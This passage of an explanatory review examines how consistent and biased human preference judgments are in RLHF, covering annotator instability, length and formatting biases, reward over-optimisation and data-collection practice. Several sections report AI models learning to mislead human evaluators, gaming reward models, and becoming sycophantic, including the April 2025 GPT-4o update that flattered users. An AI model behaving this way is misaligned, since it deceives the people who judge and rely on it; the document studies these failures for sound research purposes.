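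When participants repeated a comparison, they preferred the same response 68.0 per cent of the time. This rose to 73.9 per cent when they had first called a response "much better" and fell to 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been small, because answering "about the same" didn't count as preferring the same response. Participants' needs may also have changed between comparisons. For example, someone who wanted dinner ideas the first time may no longer have needed them the second time.

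Because there were only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 78 per cent, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still considered slight preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference.

As with agreement between experts, the rate at which people repeat their own choices doesn't show why some choices change. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of choosing her favourite each time would make the same choice twice on 68 per cent of pairs. So would someone who has a fixed opinion on 36 per cent of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. To tell weak preferences from non-attitudes, researchers would need to repeat each comparison many more times. Over ten repetitions, the person with weak preferences would make the same choice every time on 11 per cent of pairs,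 and the person who tosses coins would do so on 36 per cent.

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second of their two studies, which had 82 participants, people made their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time when the choice was controversial.

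In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that 404 people departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly every fact favoured the same patient. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20 per cent of the time will make the same choice twice 68 per cent of the time. The ChatGPT users were therefore about as consistent as people making the harder kidney choices, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

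People can give much more stable answers when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point. But different annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.445 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.688 for similarity in form. We would expect this if each annotator has her own stable idea of what counts as the same meaning, though counting a one-point change on a five-point scale as stable is generous.

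### Whether inattention explains the changes

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people who pass attention checks and judge unambiguous items consistently are still inconsistent on other items, and that this inconsistency depends on wording and content. This is their reply to the simpler explanation that annotators change their answers because they aren't paying attention.

The kidney studies offer better evidence for this reply. Boerstler and colleagues excluded every session in which a participant failed an attention check. In the remaining sessions, participants departed from their usual choice in 13 per cent of controversial cases. To produce that rate by random clicking alone, they would have had to click at random about 26 per cent of the time. They would then have departed from their usual choice just as often on the easy pairs, but they did so at most 1 per cent of the time. They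 also spent longer on the controversial pairs. When asked to confirm their choice, they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time, so accidental clicks explain few of the changes.

This rules out random clicking better than it rules out skimming. Someone who reads only half the facts will still choose correctly if all the facts favour one patient, but may choose wrongly if they conflict. An annotator comparing two long answers has far more to skim than a participant in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, who saw five facts about each patient.

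Annotators also seem to remember little about what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one the person had chosen. In 91 per cent of these cases, the participant didn't object. One participant had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

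Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences. But participants made their choices before the swap, and the experiment didn't test whether they would choose differently if they saw the pair again. They may have had good reasons and forgotten them, or assumed that the website was right. The result gives more reason to distrust annotators' explanations than to distrust their choices.

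### Whether the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it

Another reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that training a reward model doesn't require people to be consistent. The Bradley–Terry model treats one person who wavers the same as a divided group. Suppose response A would beat response B in 90 per cent of comparisons, but annotators reverse a fifth of their choices at random. A then wins 74 per cent, and the gap between the two scores falls from 2.2 to about 1, but A still scores higher. Random choices between two equally good ways of saying goodbye do no harm either, since they train the reward model to score the two responses equally.

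Wu's experiments suggest that reward models can tolerate some randomly reversed preferences. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons before training. Swapping 10 per cent of them lowered accuracy on the original test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu had to swap about 16 per cent of the pairs to halve the average score gap between winners and losers for a small reward model, and 33 per cent for a larger one.

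Reversals did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps. This is worrying because annotators probably waver most on close pairs. But Wu reversed all of these pairs, whereas an annotator choosing at random would reverse only about half.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They also accept that developers could extend the Bradley–Terry model with separate parameters for each annotator or item. But they argue that inconsistent choices have different causes that need different remedies, and that a developer can't work out from the extra parameters which remedy to use. She should discard or downweight non-attitudes, change how she asks the question if the wording sways people, and clarify a criterion that people read differently.

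They also argue that ordinary noise models can't handle inconsistency that leans in one direction. Their evidence for such a lean is weak because it comes from the measure that counts variation between prompts as instability. The concern is still reasonable, since people without an opinion may follow a habit. Developers can cancel out a habit of clicking on the left-hand response by shuffling the order. But if people tend to click on the longer response, the reward model will learn that they prefer length, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

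### When people change their minds for good reasons

Some changes in a person's judgments are improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long period of practice. Agreement between a person's two sets of labels was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, compared with about 0.32 between different people. The researchers point out that perfect agreement with the earlier labels would have meant the annotators had learned nothing.

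To find out how their participants' decisions had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and estimated how much weight the person gave to facts such as a patient's life expectancy or number of children. The people with steadier choices, about half of the total, tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should train on their later choices, or they may have grown tired, in which case the earlier choices are better.

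Many of the others changed both their choices and their weights a great deal. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed her mind, and need to ask people for their reasons. However, Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

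## When annotators favour what looks better over what is better

As a developer collects more comparisons, random errors in annotators' choices cancel out, but a bias that most annotators share remains and looks more like a real difference in quality. Suppose two responses are equally good, but annotators choose the more polished one 55 per cent of the time. After 100 comparisons, this would be hard to distinguish from an even split, because chance alone moves the result by about 5 percentage points. After 10,000, chance moves it by only half a point, and a reward model will learn to score the polished response higher.

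*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors from biases in AI judges, and the distinction also applies to people. Accepting that the square root of 36 is 7 is an error about quality. A judge is biased if its choices shift systematically with something irrelevant to the task, such as tone, while the quality stays the same. In training, though, an error that most annotators share does the same harm as a bias.

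Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the request. Length can be useful when explaining a tax form, but it is unnecessary when naming the capital of Peru. To measure how much annotators favour a feature for its own sake, researchers therefore have to separate its effect from that of the quality that often comes with it. They can alter one feature and leave the rest of the response unchanged, or use regression to estimate each feature's effect on annotators' choices across many ordinary comparisons.

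### Length

Lambert lists verbosity among the common biases in preference data, and annotators in a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues favoured longer summaries. But longer responses usually contain more information, so people may have good reason to prefer them.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, estimated the effects of length and content separately. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between AI-written answers to scientific questions. Their regression has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model:

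log-odds of choosing A = Σ wₖ · (fₖ(A) − fₖ(B)) + adjustments

Here fₖ(A) is the amount of feature k in response A, and wₖ is that feature's weight. The adjustments account for the models that wrote the responses and for the question's subject and type. The table shows how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when its lead in one feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | People | Four AI judges |
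|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2 (could be chance) | Strongly positive for Gemma and Qwen, negligible for Skywork |
| Content missing from the other response | +4.2 | Much larger than for people |
| Variety of sources cited | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama, unclear for the other two |
| Age of sources | Slightly positive (could be chance) | Slightly negative (could be chance) |

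The researchers who judged answers in SciArena preferred those with more content, and there is no clear sign that they preferred length itself. We would hope for this from people who wanted an answer to a scientific question, but the result may not hold for crowdworkers who have less interest in the answer. The regression also doesn't control for accuracy, which could be related to length.

There is more direct evidence for AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. Llama 3.3 chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. These figures need some caution, because Soumik writes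 elsewhere in the paper that all five judges preferred the shorter version.

### Formatting

Soumik also tested formatting by pairing plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. Two people compared 30 of these pairs and chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five AI judges chose it between 73 and 97 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, at 53 per cent, was close to the human figure.

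Soumik concludes that the AI judges' preference is a bias and that markdown has no real advantage in readability. The gap between people and most of the judges is large enough to take seriously. But 60 human judgements are too few to establish how people feel about markdown, since the true figure could be from about 45 to 70 per cent.

Whether lists improve a response depends on the request, so an average over all requests wouldn't settle the matter. Numbered steps help someone follow repair instructions, but headings and bullet points would look absurd in a letter of condolence. A reward model that learned one overall preference for lists would wrongly favour them in the letter, even if annotators had good reasons for every choice.

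### Confident wording

The best-known experiment on confident wording comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then had crowdworkers mark errors in the outputs. When they compared these marks with their own more careful checks, they found that the crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive responses. The crowdworkers had been asked about errors, not style, so the wording had changed what they believed about the facts.

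Confidence can be useful information. A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis should sound surer than one who is guessing, and a patient can reasonably trust her more. In this experiment, however, the responses sounded confident because of an instruction, regardless of how much the model knew.

Annotators don't always favour confident answers. InstructGPT's contractors, whose guidelines rewarded humility, seem to have preferred hedging. A developer can evidently push annotators towards confidence or hedging, and may push them too far.

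### Opening lines

Lambert describes prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response disproportionately influences the choice, but gives no figure for its effect on people. Zhou and colleagues mention a study of prefix bias in reward models, which favoured responses when certain phrases preceded the query. Because that study tested models, it can't establish how annotators read.

Researchers could easily test this with people by swapping the first sentences of two responses, leaving everything else in place, and counting how often annotators' preference changes. They would still have to decide which changes were legitimate. An opening sentence that answers the question saves the reader time, so it should count for more than a sentence in the middle, while an opening like "What a great question!" should count for nothing.

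### Citations

Hou and colleagues measured the variety of a response's sources with the Shannon index, which is 0 if all eight citations refer to one paper and 2 if they refer to four papers twice each. People preferred more variety but fewer citations overall. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, ResearchQA, which had only 169 usable comparisons. Annotators there also penalised responses whose citations didn't match the reference list.

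These preferences look reasonable. Several independent sources support a claim better than one source cited repeatedly, and a sentence with five references in brackets is tiresome to read. Unlike the annotators, the AI judges could not open the sources, so their stronger preference for variety must have come from the text alone.

More worryingly, people may trust an answer just because it has citations. Zhou and colleagues call this authority bias and illustrate it with a response that cites an invented textbook to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Hou and colleagues' results can't show whether people have this bias, because every response in their main analysis had at least one citation.

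### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used a regression to analyse existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. This held after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Sharma and colleagues also found that people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one.

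Agreeing with the user is often right, because the user may be correct or may be talking about a matter of taste. Shapira and colleagues therefore count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's belief is false.

They suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement with a false belief. An annotator may find the agreeable response kinder, even if she knows better. Or she may hold the same false belief and choose the response that agrees with her. The second explanation should matter most when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. Shapira and colleagues predict that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than having someone else judge, but they haven't tested it. Lambert points out a practical difficulty with separating the two roles. In a long conversation, the next message depends on which response won,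 so the judge would have to be available in real time.

### How training enlarges a lean

Suppose a user writes that drops of water make the sky blue. Some of the model's responses agree and others correct the mistake. If annotators choose the agreeing response 55 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.2 higher. The gap is small, but reinforcement learning multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), so with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) the odds of agreeing rise more than sevenfold.

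The result depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed half the time, it will now agree 88 per cent of the time. If it agreed 10 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 45 per cent, and if it agreed 1 per cent of the time, it rises only to 7. Shapira and colleagues give the general formula:

change in agreement = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing responses before training. m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing responses, m₀ is the average among the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all responses. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model nearly always corrects the user, so high confidence in the correct answer gives a model some protection against a biased reward.

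Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few very high scores can matter more than the typical score. Suppose every correcting response scores 0.2, while one agreeing response in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.1. Suppose also that the two kinds were equally common before training. With gentle training, where β is 1, agreement falls slightly, to 49 per cent, and a developer who tested the model would see a small improvement. If β is 0.1, agreement rises to more than 99 per cent, because training strongly favours the rare agreeing responses that score 1.

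The average score also depends on how lopsided annotators' preferences are within each pair, not only on how often they prefer agreement overall. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 55 per cent of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 10 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is grotesque. They prefer agreement in 50.5 per cent of all comparisons. But agreeing responses get the lower average score, because the reward model's scores reflect log-odds, and the log-odds against agreement in the tenth pair outweigh those in favour of it in the other nine combined.

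Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken view from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

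They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, choosing from more responses made the selected response more likely to be sycophantic. On the other prompts, it made sycophancy less likely. The reward models encouraged correction more often than agreement, but a model that endorses a third of its users' mistakes would still be a poor source of facts. Shapira and colleagues didn't vary the human data used to train these reward models, so the experiment shows the effect of a biased reward but not how much of the bias came from annotators.

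### Over-optimisation

Training against a reward model can also go wrong when annotators have no shared bias, because the model copies their choices imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of annotators. They generated 100,000 comparisons from its scores, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

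The curves followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original one, so that d measures how far optimisation has gone. When the researchers sampled n responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the gold score was

R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

and when they used reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

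Random error alone probably can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Then

expected true score = reward model's score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true scores and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, only half of any gain in the reward model's score is real, but the true score never falls as the reward model's score rises. As Gao and colleagues point out, the decline means that the noise has some other shape or that something else is going on. One possibility is that the language model has found kinds of text that the reward model systematically overrates. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives wordy, confident answers and strings of rare tokens as examples.

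Reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the possible gain in true reward has an upper limit:

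gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } )

Here, s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and q is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best of a million is not much better than the best of a thousand. If every response is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by just under 40 per cent. A developer should therefore let the model move further from the original as the data grow, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

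The square root of log M closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, also labelled by a gold model. It still fitted closely when the researchers added random errors to the labels, which supports the idea that such errors mainly raise the cost of labelling. They didn't test errors that all lean in one direction.

With a gold model, quality is by definition whatever that model scores highly. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard, people noticed that the summaries had got worse. People would be much less likely to notice a decline in quality if the worse outputs appealed to their biases.

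Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about long texts and on programming tasks with known solutions. After RLHF, people accepted the model's answers more often, but the answers were correct no more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programming tasks. People with more time might have caught more errors, but professional annotators also work quickly.

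### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update combined changes to memory and data freshness, among others, with a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial on its own, but later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, attributes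 the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the new signal.

A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a single answer rather than comparing two, so she may reward praise without seeing a franker alternative. She also wrote the prompt herself, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts.

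Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up rates, how much they used it and which responses they preferred side by side. The results suggested that people liked it. The company's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the user results, which it later called the wrong decision.

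By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to the company. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model because of problems with its behaviour even when users seemed to like the model.

### Removing one cue at a time

Once developers know that a reward model overrates something, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It is a deduction from the score of every agreeing response, equal to

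λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example of the blue sky, this comes to 0.2, exactly the advantage that the annotators' lean had given the agreeing response.

To apply the deduction, a developer needs to know which of the user's beliefs are false and detect whether a response endorses them. Shapira and colleagues warn that any detector will make mistakes, which the language model may learn to exploit, for instance by endorsing a belief by omission. They haven't tested their correction in training, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

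Length is much easier to measure than agreement, so it makes a better test of the general approach. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tried a length correction with methods such as DPO. The correction didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer an explanation. They argue that when developers stop rewarding one cue, training puts more pressure on the others. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for length and 0.5 for confident wording to a response's true quality, and the language model can produce three responses:

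| Response | Quality | Score before | Score without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and cautious | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Short and cautious | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short and overconfident | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The long response wins before the correction, and a short one wins after it, as the developer wanted, but the short response is overconfident and slightly worse. The bonus for confidence existed before the correction, but the effect of length had masked it.

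Something like this happened when Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The model's responses became shorter and expressed more confidence. Its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

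It is less certain that the length penalty did so by pushing the model towards another cue. A model that has to write less may simply drop its caveats and the reasoning that helped it find the answer. In either case, a developer who checked only response length would have counted the penalty as a success.

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses written before the corrected training began. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or made the responses worse, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. Because the set contains the kinds of text the old model wrote, it misses damage that appears in the new model's responses. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none came with the evidence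 needed to rule out these failures.

They recommend that developers optimise at least two different language models against the corrected reward and examine what those models write. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. These checks would have exposed the problem with the length penalty, because trivia questions have known answers. For a quality like tone, developers would have to ask people which responses are better, and those people may share the bias the correction was meant to remove.

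## What is done to make comparisons more consistent

Developers can prevent some inconsistencies by collecting comparisons more carefully, and they can also correct a reward model after training it. Suppose a company wants its model to explain science to children, and plans to have three people judge each of 10,000 pairs of answers like the two about the blue sky. If each judgement takes 12 minutes, as it did for Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators, the work will take 6,000 hours, so a flaw in the design would be expensive.

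### Choosing prompts that people can judge

Zhang and colleagues traced about a fifth of the diverging preferences in their two datasets to unclear prompts. Given only "explain the sky", one response might cover its colour and another the layers of the atmosphere.

The company could drop such prompts or rewrite them. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) tested both approaches on 32,000 prompts in *Instruction Quality Matters*. They sampled two responses to each prompt, and if either got a low score from a reward model, GPT-4o criticised the prompt and rewrote it, up to three times. A small Llama model trained on the resulting comparisons had a win rate of 47.8 per cent on MT-Bench, a test marked by an AI judge, compared with 39.7 per cent when trained with the original prompts. Filtering out weak examples instead lowered the win rate to 34.1 per cent.

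This is only indirect evidence about consistency, because a reward model picked the winners and nobody measured whether people agreed more often about the new prompts. Human reviewers found that 88.4 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept the main intent of the original task. Real children will also keep typing "explain the sky". If the company rewrites every prompt like that, it will never learn from its data whether people want the model to guess or to ask.

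### Writing guidelines with worked cases

Guidelines are meant to stop annotators from interpreting a criterion differently. For the sky prompt, they could include a worked example in which answer A beats answer B because a child may remember a false explanation for years, while a long one takes her only a minute. Annotators who follow this example will agree more often, but partly because the company has made the choice for them.

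Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how much it helps to give annotators guidance. The same annotators checked three similar sets of existing comparisons, with a different amount of help for each, and the researchers trained a reward model on each checked set. Without any of this data, the reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. The average was 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 72.1 when they also had notes on each pair, including a guideline written for that pair. It was 74.2 with the full protocol, which added search engines and AI assistants.

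Before the annotators checked the three sets, the scores of reward models trained on them already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided judgement could be chance. The gain of 3.2 probably isn't. These scores measure the reward model, not agreement between annotators. The protocol may also help less with tone, because annotators can use a search engine to check what scatters sunlight but not whether an explanation sounds friendly.

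### Screening and training annotators

Screening is supposed to exclude people who are careless or misunderstand the task. OpenAI screened the contractors for InstructGPT partly by checking how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, while a separate group who hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. This comparison gives no evidence that screening raised agreement, though it doesn't rule out a benefit, because the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

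A candidate might also fail such a test because she knows more about ten-year-olds than the researchers do, so the company could ask her to explain a few of her choices before rejecting her. Training raises a similar problem, because an annotator who learns to match the example answers may only be learning to predict what the company wants.

### Order, repeats and ties

Some annotators tend to click on the response on one side of the screen. Suppose an annotator clicks on the left without thinking in 20 per cent of comparisons, and otherwise prefers response A 73 per cent of the time. A wins 78 per cent of the time if it is always on the left, but 68 per cent if the software shuffles the order. Shuffling removes the advantage of being on the left, but the careless clicks still add noise, which shrinks the gap between the two responses' scores from 1 to about 0.8.

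The company can measure an annotator's habit of favoring one side by showing her some pairs again with the sides swapped. If her preference is stable, she will pick the same response, which is now on the other side. If she picks the left both times in far more pairs than she picks the right both times, she habitually favors the left. If the two outcomes are about equally common, she is probably wavering between the responses.

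Repeating comparisons measures inconsistency but doesn't reduce it, and a precise measurement takes many repeats. If 80 out of 100 repeated choices match the originals, the true match rate could be from about 72 to 88 per cent. That is precise enough to describe the workforce as a whole, but a company would need 100 repeats from each person to judge individuals with the same precision.

Besides sparing annotators arbitrary choices, a tie option can teach the reward model to score equally good answers alike. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models do this, using prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one to do well. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers,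 so that training rewards naming a correct colour more than it rewards choosing "red" over another correct colour. The paper tests finished reward models and doesn't compare training data with and without ties.

### Assigning several people and keeping their answers

A company that can pay for 30,000 judgements could have 30,000 pairs judged once each, but it wouldn't see which pairs divide people. Having three people judge each of 10,000 pairs would give it a rough idea, but it would cover fewer pairs. A compromise is to have five people judge each of 1,000 pairs and one person judge each of another 25,000. The repeated judgements show how much people disagree and about what, while the single judgements give the reward model a wide range of examples.

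A reviewer can settle disagreements that arise because someone missed an error. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used a similar procedure to correct the responses themselves. Annotators scored 5,660 AI-written responses and critiqued any that seemed unsatisfactory. A language model then used the critiques to rewrite 163 responses, and 28 needed a further round. A final human checker then approved every response. But the researchers had divided the responses among five annotators, so only one annotator scored each response, and the checker's approval can't show how many other people would have agreed.

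Where annotators' tastes differ, the company should keep all their choices, each with an anonymous code for the annotator, the date and the order in which the responses appeared. Zhang and colleagues could restore the excluded HelpSteer2 annotations only because someone had kept them.

Privacy can make it impossible to measure how stable a person's preferences are. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where unpaid volunteers ask their own questions, compare two anonymous models' answers and learn the models' names after voting. By February 2026, the site had collected more than 250,000 votes. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a brand. But visitors don't need an account, so researchers can't tell whether two votes a month apart came from the same person. The volunteers are also self-selected, and many come from schools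 and universities.

### Six weeks and half a million dollars

Companies often buy comparisons from a specialised vendor. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000, with data delivered weekly for six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. They use the early weeks to calibrate the work, and the buyer expects to discard more of the data from those weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model.

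Weekly delivery lets the buyer catch a misunderstanding before it affects the whole batch. If annotators in the first week treat "for a ten-year-old" as meaning "as short as possible", the company can add a worked example. But choices made before and after the change then follow different rules, which is another reason to discard some of the early data.

The buyer can't easily pause the work to think, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and coding. The buyer's software also has to be ready to train on each delivery. A team doing this for the first time may still be collecting comparisons in the last week from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model. His account draws on industry experience and includes no measurements of how consistency changes from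 week to week.

### Why the responses should come from the model being trained

A company's annotators should compare answers from its own current model, because those answers contain the mistakes the company needs to correct. If another model tends to be long-winded and the company's own model tends to oversimplify, comparisons of the other model's answers will mostly train the reward model on length. The company's model also changes during training, so later batches of comparisons should use newer versions of it.

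Lambert supports this advice with a study he worked on with Malik and colleagues. They trained one language model from the Tulu 3 family with reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table leaves out three reward models that scored poorly on the benchmark.

| Model the reward model started from | Comparisons used | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's score after training |
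|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models that started from Llama had the best benchmark scores, but the Tulu language model improved least when it was trained on their scores. These reward models were also better than the others at picking the best of 16 answers from the same Tulu model, so they could evidently rate its answers well, and the problem arose only in training.

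The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. This experiment changed which model the reward model started from, whereas the advice concerns whose responses the annotators compare. The Skywork-only reward models come closer to testing it, because they leave out the Tulu comparisons, which include responses from the model the researchers were training. Leaving those comparisons out lowered scores by one to four points, but it also changed the prompts, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the responses.

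### Letting AI models label some of the comparisons

In AI feedback, an AI model chooses the better response in place of a person. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), AI feedback is generally more consistent than human feedback, but suits well-defined tasks better than questions of value or subtle context. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) credits Bai and colleagues with introducing the method in 2022, using AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. The survey lists the high cost of human annotation as one reason for interest in the method.

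A consistent judge can still be biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI model prefers a response and the probability that people do. If 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and the AI model chooses it every time, the model is biased by this definition, because its choices don't reflect the 40 per cent who disagree.

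Developers can try to send only the difficult pairs to people, as Miranda and colleagues proposed in 2025. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have GPT-4o label every pair, then look for labels that are probably wrong. To find them, they train a reward model on GPT-4o's choices. If the reward model scores GPT-4o's winner below the loser, or only slightly above it, the label doesn't fit the pattern of the others. People judge a selection of these doubtful pairs, and the researchers combine the corrected pairs with the clearly labelled ones and retrain the reward model.

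With human labels for 6 per cent of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, accuracy on new pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7 per cent to 89.6. Repeating the procedure without human labels brought almost no improvement. The researchers also trained a language model on each version of the data and had an AI judge compare its responses with those of the starting model:

| Source of the labels | Win rate, Anthropic's comparisons | Win rate, summaries |
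|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
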